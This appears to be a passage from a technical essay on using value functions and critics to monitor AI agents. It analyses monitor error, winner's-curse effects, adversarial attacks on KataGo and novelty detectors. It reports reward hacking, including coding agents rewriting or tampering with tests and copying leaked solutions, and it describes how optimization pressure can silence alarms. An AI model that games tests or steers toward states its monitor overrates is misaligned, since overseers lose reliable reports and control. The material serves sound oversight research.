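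This helps explain why agents often act almost perfectly on value estimates that are far off. Farahmand (2011) proved that the loss from acting on estimates with a maximum error of ε grows no faster than ε raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ measures how rarely the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm and that noise rarely reverses a large gap. Most of the harm occurs when the gap is about as large as the noise.

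An overseer can tolerate less error in the values than an agent can, because the agent compares only a handful of actions, while the overseer has to rank every bad step against every harmless one.

### When neighbouring errors differ

If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the drop at a step is the value before it minus the value after it. The error in the drop is the difference between the errors in those two values. If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then

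$$\text{standard deviation of the error in a drop} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the errors in two neighbouring values each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are independent, the error in the drop between them has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the drop is less accurate than the values. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that figure falls to 0.09. Neighbouring states share most of their text, so their errors may be correlated enough for a critic with poor values to still measure drops fairly well.

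When a value function overestimates a single state, it shows a false rise as the agent enters that state and a false drop of the same size as the agent leaves. An overseer who sees a drop directly after an equally large rise should suspect an overestimate, although the same pattern would appear if the agent made a lucky find and immediately wasted it.

The problem is larger when the critic is wrong about a whole kind of situation. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, even a clearly inferior action can appear best if it leads to a region of strongly biased values. An overseer looking for drops in value can therefore miss a real one when the agent enters such a region, or see a false one when it leaves.

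Value flattening does its damage at serious mistakes, where the critic's error changes by nearly the full size of the fall.

### Twenty bad steps among 10,000

Suppose an overseer has logs of 10,000 steps. Twenty of the steps cut the chance of success by 0.4, and the rest don't change it. The critic estimates each step's drop with an independent, normally distributed error, and an alarm goes off when the estimated drop reaches 0.3.

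With an error of standard deviation 0.1, the threshold lies one standard deviation below the true drop, so the alarm goes off for 84% of the bad steps, or about 17. A harmless step sets it off only if its error exceeds three standard deviations, which happens 0.135% of the time. That gives about 13 false alarms, so more than half of the alarms are real. The table shows the results for larger errors or smaller true drops.

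| True drop | Standard deviation of the error | Alarm at | Bad steps caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 17 | 4,990 |

Doubling the error loses only three of the catches but multiplies the false alarms by 50. With true drops of 0.1, the same threshold would catch an average of one bad step in every two such collections of logs. Catching 17 would require lowering the threshold to zero and reading half of all steps. A critic that understates drops in value can cause the same problem even when the mistakes are serious. If it registers only a quarter of each drop, a true drop of 0.4 looks like one of 0.1, while the noise may be no smaller.

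Pairwise accuracy can be high even when many harmless steps rank above the bad ones. With errors of 0.1, a randomly chosen bad step outranks a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time, but about 23 harmless steps still rank above the average bad one. With errors of 0.2, about 785 harmless steps rank above the average bad one, yet pairwise accuracy is 92%, which would be an excellent AUC in most of the experiments described so far.

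The average size of the errors can be misleading too. Suppose the errors on harmless steps have a standard deviation of 0.1, and this then rises to 0.3 on 1% of those steps. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.100 to 0.104, but the number of false alarms more than doubles, from 13 to 29. An overseer choosing between critics should therefore look at how often very large errors occur, as well as the average error size.

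The example also simplifies the harmless steps. In real logs, many of them change the chance of success a little, and some show large drops in it from bad luck alone. An overseer would have to read those steps as well, even with an exact critic.

### The largest errors rise to the top

Ranking steps by a noisy score tends to put those with large errors near the top. Among 9,980 harmless steps with errors of standard deviation 0.2, the largest false drop will be about 0.77 on average, nearly twice the size of a real mistake in the example. Taking the maximum of several Q-values inflates the result for the same reason. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. The paper's simulations, whose figures Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected,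 show that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the researchers scored them on a small set of questions. They also tested the versions on hundreds of other questions to find out how good they really were. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, its real advantage over the group average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task.

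A simple formula accounts for most of this. If *s* is the spread of true quality among the candidates, *e* is the spread of the errors that they don't share, and both are roughly normal, then

$$\text{expected true advantage} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} \times \text{measured advantage}$$

Hu and Tang estimated the factor from one run's own scores and multiplied the winners' advantages by it. The corrected average was within 0.6 percentage points of the held-out result, while the uncorrected average was off by 5 points.

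When mistakes are rare, the correction can be large. Suppose the critic shows a drop of exactly 0.4 at one step in the 10,000-step example. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that the step is really bad is 86%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the chance is only 1.5%, because far more harmless steps than bad ones would show the same drop. In the second case, an overseer who reported that the flagged step lowered the true value by 40 percentage points would nearly always be wrong.

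Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly argues that uncorrected estimates from randomised experiments should work well for someone who only wants to implement the best treatment. Selection exaggerates the scores at the top of an overseer's list, but if all steps are equally noisy, no reordering would improve the list.

The ranking becomes less accurate when some steps are noisier than others. Suppose true drops have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero. One step shows a drop of 0.35 with an error standard deviation of 0.05, and another shows a drop of 0.50 with an error standard deviation of 0.2. The formula multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, giving expected true drops of 0.28 and 0.10. The raw list ranks the second step higher, even though its expected true drop is smaller. Steps in confusing parts of a run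 will tend to rank near the top, whether or not the agent did anything wrong there.

A critic that is accurate on average can still produce a misleading anomaly ranking. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model trained on data from randomised treatments is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet the treatment it predicts to be best achieves nothing. The model is wrong in a region that the random data rarely cover but that optimisation selects. Splitting the data into separate samples doesn't help there, because the model has the wrong functional form. An overseer should therefore measure a critic's accuracy on the steps it ranks highest, where it may be much worse than average.

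### Hard tasks and bad habits

Even exact values can produce a misleading ranking, because a low value may mean only that the task is hard. If one run has a 10% chance of success throughout and another falls from 90% to 40% after a blunder, sorting by predicted failure ranks the first run above the second.

The task may also be defective. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studied coding tasks built from real changes to open-source projects and graded by automatic tests. Tasks that an agent never solved in several attempts were much more likely to be badly specified. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read, and some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the request. A value near zero on such a task may correctly predict that a sensible solution will fail a faulty test.

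Ranking by drops in value adjusts for task difficulty but favours mistakes on easy tasks. A run with a 10% chance of success can't fall by more than 0.10, even if the agent deletes the whole project. An overseer could instead rank changes in the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 is about three times as large as one from 0.90 to 0.80. But the scale also magnifies small errors near zero. If a critic's estimate fluctuates between 0.01 and 0.02, the change is almost as large as the fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

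Values also depend on the policy's habits. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake with probability *p*, and that its chance of success is *V*<sub>good</sub> if it avoids the mistake and *V*<sub>bad</sub> if it doesn't. The value before the step is the weighted average of the two, so the visible drop when the agent errs is

$$\big[(1-p)V_{\text{good}} + pV_{\text{bad}}\big] - V_{\text{bad}} = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}})$$

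The bug-fixing agent deleted the configuration file one time in ten, so the drop in value was 0.45 out of a possible 0.50. If it deleted the file half the time, the drop would be 0.25, and if it always deleted the file, there would be no drop. An alarm set at 0.3 would not go off for this mistake if the agent made it more than 40% of the time.

A drop therefore measures how much worse the agent did than usual, which helps an overseer find lapses. To find bad habits, the overseer needs a different comparison, such as the value of the best alternative action or a critic trained on a more careful policy. Such a critic adds its own errors when the careful policy and the agent's policy reach different states.

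### An accurate forecast of the wrong reward

So far, the critic has predicted the outcome that the overseer cares about. That is not true in the earlier case where the bug-fixing agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass. If the agent does this just before submitting, the predicted reward rises from 0.30 to 1, while the chance of a real fix, which is what the overseer wants, falls from 0.30 to 0.

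On a list sorted by drops, this step should score +0.30, but it scores −0.70, the lowest in the run. An alarm for low values also does not fire from then on, because the critic correctly predicts a pass. The error of 1.0 is far larger than most true gaps between steps, and better training of the critic would not reduce it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the intended reward *r*\* and the reward used in training *r̃* the proxy gap. Even an exact value function for the training reward differs from the one the overseer wants by the proxy gaps still to come:

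$$V_{r^*}(s) - V_{\tilde r}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \left(r^*_{t+k} - \tilde r_{t+k}\right) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The pairwise condition applies to the proxy gap as it does to any other error. If the gap is about the same at every step, the ranking still holds. But reward hacking, earning the training reward while failing at the intended task, creates a large gap at some steps and not at others, so it can change the ranking.

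The value a critic assigns to cheating depends on whether the cheating works. *The Verification Horizon* reports test results for one coding agent after the researchers removed some known loopholes, for example by deleting later versions of the code from the project history.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
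| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Runs with tampering passed less often than average, so a low-value alarm might have caught some of them. Runs in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution passed more often than average, so a critic that detected this behaviour would probably rate them as safer. These correlations don't establish causes, however. The agent may have tampered mostly when it was already failing, in which case the low value would reflect its earlier difficulties.

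Further training can make such shortcuts common. When *The Verification Horizon* trained a model without monitoring its behaviour, 69% of its runs on three benchmarks passed the tests, but about two-fifths of those passes involved a suspicious shortcut. Adding a monitor that penalised shortcuts during training cut passes with a detected shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6% of all runs and raised passes without one from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitor produced the final counts, so any shortcuts it missed would be counted as clean passes. A critic trained on test results alone would have treated both kinds of pass as success.

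The amount of reward can be almost useless for telling genuine answers from exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined answers that a reward model had scored above 0.85. On a coding task, 2 were genuine and 303 exploited a flaw. The reward model's internal activations separated the two groups clearly, although its output did not. A critic's activations might also contain more information than its predicted value, but this would need a separate test because the experiment examined a reward model.

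### Can an unexplained rise give cheating away?

Ranking the steps by how much the value rises would catch the rewritten tests, but also many honest successes, because a good idea and a successful cheat can both raise the value sharply.

The rise also shrinks as the agent cheats more often, for the same reason that habitual mistakes cause no drop. If rewriting the tests lifts the chance of a pass from 0.30 to 1, the rise is (1 − *p*) × 0.70, where *p* is the probability that the agent cheats. It is 0.63 for an agent that cheats one time in ten and 0.07 for one that cheats nine times in ten. An overseer is therefore most likely to notice the first few cases, provided that the critic's estimates stay accurate as the policy changes.

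Opryshko and colleagues built a safeguard that checks experiences whose reward differs sharply from the prediction. It trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the current reward model and value function. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the safeguard discards the experience.

In one test, an agent had to push a box upward, but a faulty tile also gave it 5 points for a move that sent the box down. The agent first trained in a version without the tile. The safeguard then kept it from exploiting the tile, while an ordinary agent learned to press the tile repeatedly. Across four such grid games and three simulated robots, agents with the safeguard performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

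In one variation of the experiment, the program discarded every surprising reward without a further check. This also threw away useful experience, and the agent never reached the best performance. In another variation, the program compared the policy before and after single training updates. This didn't reliably stop the cheating, because the reward model and the critic had already learned to value the new behaviour by the time the policy changed. Surprise was useful for choosing what to check, but the check had to use values that the cheating had not yet altered.

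The safeguard therefore depends on starting with data free of cheating. Without that first stage of training, the agent cheated as much as an ordinary one. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that the safeguard would fail where the reward is misleading from the start, as in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. A reward model that had already learned to score the bonuses highly would also score the circling highly.

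The closest test on language models checks for values that are high too early. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model using a loophole needs little of its written reasoning to get the reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at once, and records the average training reward at each point. These averages are sampled values for a policy that must answer immediately. The suspicion score is the area under the curve they form.

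Suppose forced answers earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. The area under this curve is 0.30. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, for an area of 0.95. The values in the second run barely rise because the leaked answer was available from the beginning, so an overseer who looked only for sudden changes would miss the copying.

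Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models to exploit them. They compared TRACE with a language model that monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cheating caught and has a maximum of 1. In one experiment, where the correct answer was hidden in the problem, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

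An easy question also produces high values early, and so does a model that keeps writing after it has found the answer. TRACE sets its threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, which works less well if the model already cheats at that stage. The loopholes in its tests were also simpler than many real ones. Still, the results are good evidence that expected reward can reveal cheating when an overseer knows how quickly honest work should earn reward. They don't show that a learned critic would do as well, because TRACE samples real answers at every point.

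Researchers have also used sudden rises in the reward itself as a warning sign. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, included them in one of six automatic detectors. Together, the detectors caught 82% of the cheating in runs that experts had labelled, and 78% of their alarms were correct. These figures don't show how well sudden rises work on their own, because they cover all six detectors, some of which compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective. An overseer who had that measure could train a critic on it instead.

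Cheating can look like progress throughout training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, secretly added a bonus for features such as self-praise to an AI judge's scores. In six of eight settings, the trained model learned to exploit the bonus. Its rewarded score kept climbing while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The exploitation tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers, which is also when an overseer would find it hardest to distinguish the feature from answer quality.

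Whether a rise counts as "unexplained" therefore depends on its cause as well as its size. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on detecting anomalous behaviour, Neyman (2023) proposed finding the internal features that explain a model's high reward on trusted examples, then checking whether the same features explain a new success. If they don't, the model may have succeeded for a different reason. This check would distinguish a familiar kind of insight from a new kind of cheating better than the size of a rise can, but Neyman presented it as a research plan with many open problems.

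An overseer might instead train a second critic on the intended outcome and look for steps where the two critics disagree. That requires labels for real success, and the disagreement would still be ambiguous. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied an agent that processed orders and received a visible score for the share it had marked complete. In 60 runs, the agent tried to manipulate the score 14 times, but the score also exceeded the real progress in 29 honest failures. An alarm triggered by a score higher than the real progress would have sent a reviewer at least two honest failures for every attempt at manipulation.

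### Better than random inspection?

A value-based ranking arguably doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. People can read only a small part of the logs, so the ranking only has to beat choosing steps at random. The table gives the expected number of bad steps, out of 20, that an overseer would find near the top of the list in the 10,000-step example.

| Order of inspection | Found in the first 20 steps | Found in the first 200 steps |
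|---|---|---|
| True drops of 0.4, errors of 0.1 | 15 | 19 |
| True drops of 0.4, errors of 0.2 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| True drops of 0.1, errors of 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Even the worst of these rankings finds about 15 times as many bad steps as random inspection in the first 20 steps inspected, and about 7 times as many in the first 200. The critic that produced 667 false alarms does much better by this measure because the overseer stops after a fixed number of steps instead of reading every alarm. The reply is right about honest mistakes, as long as nobody assumes the unread steps are safe.

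For finding successful cheating, a ranking by drops in value is worse than chance. It puts the rewritten tests at the bottom of the list, where nobody will read them, whereas random inspection gives every step the same small chance of being read. An overseer can partly compensate by spending some of the reading time on random steps, but this is a slow way to find rare faults. If 20 in every 10,000 steps are bad, the overseer has to read about 1,500 random steps to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

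To test a ranking, an overseer can use two numbers for the first *k* steps on the list:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{faults among the first } k}{k} \qquad \text{share caught at } k = \frac{\text{known faults among the first } k}{\text{all known faults}}$$

Precision at *k* needs no special preparation. *k* should be the number of steps that people will read. Reviewers judge the top *k* steps mixed with random ones, without seeing the scores, so that a high score can't influence their verdict. A single mistake that puts several neighbouring steps on the list should count once.

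Measuring the share of faults caught requires faults whose positions are known, and in ordinary logs the faults far down the list are unknown. The overseer can plant some, for example by making the agent take a harmful action in a sandbox and letting it continue. With a modest number of planted faults, the estimate is still rough. If 40 of 50 appear among the first *k*, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 67% to 89%. Planted faults also need to resemble the agent's own, because a crude mistake may cause a larger drop in value than the faults that matter.

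Evaluations should report results separately for each kind of fault. Kezendirane had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial language model, read the logs of the order-processing agent. Gemini caught 9 of the 14 attempts at manipulation and flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures. It caught none of the 25 cases where the agent raised its score in a way that Gemini's instructions didn't mention, although it usually described the action correctly. An overall percentage would have depended mostly on how many cases of each kind the test contained.

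Random order is also a weak baseline. A check with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts in Kezendirane's study, with one false alarm among the honest failures. An overseer should compare a value-based list with simple rules, such as flagging every edit to a test file, and count the faults that only the value-based list ranks at the top.

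## What happens in situations the value function was not trained on?

A critic outputs a value for any situation, including ones unlike its training data, and an overseer can't tell from the value alone that it is a guess. Overseers will often have this problem, because the situations they most want judged are rare. The Go program KataGo played 250 games against an opponent trained to exploit it. After its last move in every game, it put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. A separate detector for unfamiliar situations can help, but the best of fifteen in a November 2026 test raised false alarms on 13% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of faulty ones.

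Suppose a kind of mistake occurs once in 5,000 steps. A critic trained on 100,000 steps has about 20 examples of it, each with a single outcome. If half the runs with this mistake recover, the average of 20 outcomes has a standard error of 0.11. For a mistake one-tenth as common, there are two examples and the standard error is 0.35. The critic's estimate then depends mostly on which common states the network represents similarly.

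### Actions that the data never contain

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed collection of past runs. An overseer who trains a critic on stored logs is in the same position. The reward and next state in a Q-learning target come from the data, but the maximum covers every possible next action, including those that no recorded run took in that state. The network's value estimates for those actions are guesses that no recorded outcome can correct. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting error "extrapolation error".

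Suppose the logs contain only one action in some state, worth 0.5, and the critic values it exactly. Ten untried actions are each worth 0.3, and the critic's estimates for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of those ten estimates averages 0.61, and it exceeds 0.5 in 82% of such states. In those states, a policy trained on this critic will choose an action worth 0.3 over one worth 0.5, and bootstrapping will pass the inflated value back to earlier states.

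An agent that could still act would try the overrated action, get less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. An agent trained on fixed data can't try the action, so longer training on the same logs doesn't remove the error. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several algorithms on Atari games, using data that a single agent had collected. Existing algorithms played worse than that agent. The algorithms that played best also had stable value estimates.

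This matters more for some oversight questions than for others. A critic trained by regression on the outcomes of recorded runs never needs a value for an untried action. It can still be wrong in rare states, but its errors don't feed into its own training targets. The stakes score is much more vulnerable because it subtracts the lowest Q-value in a state from the highest. The ten untried actions above are all equally good, so the true stakes are zero, but the estimated gap averages 0.62. A list sorted by stakes would therefore tend to put the steps with the least data at the top.

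### Deliberately low values

The 2018 paper's remedy was to keep the policy close to the actions in the data. Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the values instead. They added a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

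Here *D* is the fixed data and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term depends mainly on the highest Q-values in a state, so reducing it lowers the Q-values of whichever actions look best. The second term raises the Q-values of the actions recorded in the data. If the critic overrates an action that never appears in the data, the penalty only lowers that action's Q-value. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the policy's average Q-value in a state does not exceed its true value.

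This protects an agent from chasing imaginary rewards, but it makes the values harder to read. In the simplest case, where the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, a single update changes each entry by

$$-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

in addition to the ordinary update. The data contain the action with frequency β, and μ is the weight that the penalty gives it.

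At step 3 of the bug-fixing run, the agent leaves the configuration file alone nine times in ten, and the true values of leaving and deleting it are 0.75 and 0.25. With α = 0.05 and a weight of ½ on each action, the conservative values are 0.77 and 0.05, so the deletion looks even worse than it is. If the rare action were harmless and also worth 0.75, the critic would value it at 0.55 and give it an advantage of −0.20, only because the agent seldom takes it.

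A low conservative value can therefore mean danger or a lack of data, and the number alone doesn't show which. An overseer might want an alarm that also reacts to unusual actions, but shouldn't read these values as probabilities of success. Bootstrapping also passes the reductions back to earlier states, which may have plenty of data.

Some later methods again restrain the policy. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025), for example, trains the critic without such a penalty and keeps the policy close to a model of the recorded actions. Values from such a critic are easier to interpret, although those for untried actions are still guesses. An overseer who inherits a critic needs to know whether it was trained with the penalty.

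### KataGo's estimates in lost games

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents, called adversaries, to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network includes a value head, which estimates the chance of winning and learns from games KataGo plays against itself. The adversaries play badly by ordinary standards and lose to human amateurs.

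The first adversary faced KataGo with look-ahead search turned off. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The table shows the estimates near the end of 250 games.

| Quantity | Estimate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's chance of winning, according to KataGo | Above 99.5% in every game | 1.2% |
| Adversary's chance of winning, according to the adversary | 98.6% | 98.8% |

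On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that these games differed too much from the ones KataGo had played against itself. The adversary's accurate estimates show that a neural network can judge such positions if it has trained on them. Another possible explanation is that KataGo had learned to predict who would win games against itself, and a copy of KataGo might not have found the reply that won these games. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both would worry an overseer.

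A second adversary also beat KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be far stronger than any human. In those games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before it lost a large group of stones. The change score would have identified the wrong move as the mistake. A Go expert examined 25 of the lost games and found that the last point at which KataGo could still have won came 6.4 moves before the capture on average. In another 25 games, where KataGo had searched far more deeply, that point came 8.4 moves before the capture on average. An overseer who finds a sudden collapse in value should therefore also read the steps leading up to it.

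More computation helped to some extent. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 look-ahead simulations. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of them.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from the kind of position that had caused trouble. One of the resulting networks won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, with the network at a higher search setting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries, running the defended programs at 65,536 simulations per move.

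| Defence | Games lost |
|---|---|
| More training from example positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

These figures are game results, so they show that the weakness survived but not how wrong the value estimates were. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, wrote that a later network evaluated these positions much better, but mostly when the capture was only a few moves away. If so, its value estimates would still have given late warning of the capture.

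*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Its mean squared error in recognising the troublesome patterns was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network, and the adversary's estimated success rate was 24% rather than 70%. But the test used 24 existing games, so it doesn't show how the network would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

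Adding known failures to a critic's training data can therefore fix those failures without fixing close variants. General improvement does not guarantee robustness either. The transformer network of Tseng and colleagues became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger at ordinary Go.

### Innocent shift, policy drift and optimization pressure

The errors an overseer should expect in an unfamiliar situation depend partly on why the agent entered it. An adversary searches for positions that its opponent handles badly, but most agents enter unfamiliar situations for other reasons.

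In an innocent shift, the surroundings change without anyone targeting the critic, as when a company updates a software library or a new customer makes an odd request. The critic can then overestimate or underestimate values, and the size of its errors depends partly on the type of critic. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, critics that reason in words had smaller errors than ordinary critics. A change in the environment doesn't always change the correct Q-values. If a server words its messages differently and the agent acts as before, every true value stays the same, but the critic's estimates may change because the messages are part of its input. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) argues that any change in how an environment behaves forces at least a proportional change in the correct Q-values, but its proof uses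 an upper bound on the effect of the change where it needs a lower bound.

Policy drift occurs when the developer keeps training the agent after the critic has stopped learning. Suppose the critic was exact for the old policy π, and the agent now follows π′. The critic's error is then

$$V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k A^{\pi}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

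The error is the sum of the advantages of the new policy's future actions, calculated with the old policy's value function. Under the old policy these advantages average zero, so an overseer can test for drift by averaging the TD errors over many fresh runs. A clearly positive average means the agent now does better than the critic predicts. With γ = 1, the test compares the average outcome with the average first prediction. It misses drift that raises some values and lowers others by the same amount.

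The one advantage of an outdated critic is that its value estimate still drops at mistakes that have since become habits. Developers could keep old critics to detect these mistakes, although the new policy will gradually reach states that the old policy rarely visited.

Optimization pressure arises when a developer trains the policy to improve a score derived from the critic, for example by penalizing drops in value so that the agent sets off fewer alarms. The agent can improve its score by behaving better or by moving to states that the critic overrates, and the score alone doesn't reveal which happened. Suppose the critic badly overrates one state in a thousand. After an ordinary distribution shift, the agent might enter such states occasionally. Under optimization pressure, it could learn to reach them in most runs, which would stop the alarms without fixing the behavior that caused them.

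The games against KataGo suggest that an adversary can find rare errors with little training. Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, although the adversary was trained to win, not to raise KataGo's estimates.

Even ordinary PPO can push the agent somewhat toward states the critic overrates when λ is below 1, because the critic's errors then bias the updates. But PPO also keeps training the critic on new runs, which lowers the overrated values as the agent reaches those states. A frozen critic isn't corrected this way. Keeping an oversight critic's scores out of training is safer. If a developer has trained the agent on those scores, calibration results from before that training no longer apply.

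### Can a novelty detector say when to ignore the critic?

A novelty detector scores how much a situation differs from normal data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes their purpose as letting an agent recognise when it is no longer competent, so that it can defer or switch to a safe controller. An overseer could similarly disregard the critic whenever the novelty score is high.

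The value function might even detect unfamiliar situations itself. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) explores this for robots. The idea is that a robot's internal estimate of progress should stop rising when blur or an obstacle keeps it from advancing. This fails if the estimate stays high in unfamiliar states, as KataGo's did.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen separate detectors in six simulated environments, with ten policies in each. Their main comparison used four faults: noisy sensor readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and an actuator that sticks. One of their methods trains a network on normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then measures how improbable the actual next state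 was:

$$n_t = -\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad z_t = \frac{|n_t - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t}$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from normal runs at the same time step. The novelty score is the average of *z* over the last 20 steps.

The best detector combined this forward prediction with a backward one, from the next state to the previous one. Its average AUC was 0.958, compared with 0.864 for a detector based on disagreement among several predictors. At the threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler forward-only method, which reacted sooner and did not differ significantly from it on either measure.

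They compared each faulty step with the same point in a fault-free run, because novelty scores tend to drift as a run goes on. In an earlier test, one detector had an AUC of 0.90 when the researchers compared late steps with early ones, but only 0.54 when they compared steps from the same point in different runs. An overseer who compares late steps with early ones may therefore be detecting only that the run has gone on for a long time.

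In a log of 10,000 steps, 20 of them unfamiliar, the best detector's error rates would mean 19 correct alarms and about 1,280 false ones, which is far too many to read. This many alarms would be more tolerable if the overseer only used them to decide when to disregard the critic. The overseer would then lose the critic's help on 13% of the steps and have to check some of those another way.

The 20-step average also suits lasting faults, like those in the experiment, which continued to the end of the run. A single strange step contributes only a twentieth of the score. Without averaging, the AUC fell by about 0.04 at medium fault severity.

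A larger gap is that these methods mainly check whether the environment responds as expected. If a coding agent deletes an important file, the command works as expected, so these methods may not flag it even if the agent has never worked without that file. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach unfamiliar states through a series of predictable steps. They tried adding a score for unusual combinations of state and action, which brought no clear benefit, but the faults they tested were not of this type. In KataGo's games, a detector that modelled only the rules would have found nothing unusual, whereas one that predicted the opponent's replies might have flagged the adversary's strange moves.

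A critic can also be right about an unfamiliar state, and value flattening produces large errors in ordinary ones. Mittag and colleagues measured how well the detectors found planted faults, but did not check any critic's accuracy. Before letting a detector overrule a critic, an overseer should check the critic against reference values on some flagged steps and some unflagged ones. If the critic's errors are about the same size in both groups, the novelty score is no reason to trust the critic less on the flagged steps.

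## How can values be checked against fresh outcomes?

An overseer can check a critic by returning to a state, letting the agent finish the task from there many times, and comparing the average return with the prediction. With twenty runs, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of at most 0.11. That is enough to detect a badly wrong value, but distinguishing two states whose values differ by 0.1 takes about 200 runs from each. Checking only whether neighbouring predictions are consistent takes much less work, but on simulated robots the critics with the most consistent predictions usually had the least accurate values. An overseer can also use 19 held-out normal runs to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of normal runs on average, even if the critic is poor.

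### The check, step by step

The procedure below follows the one that Chen and colleagues used to build their benchmark, with some additions for oversight.

1. Set aside tasks that the critic has never trained on.
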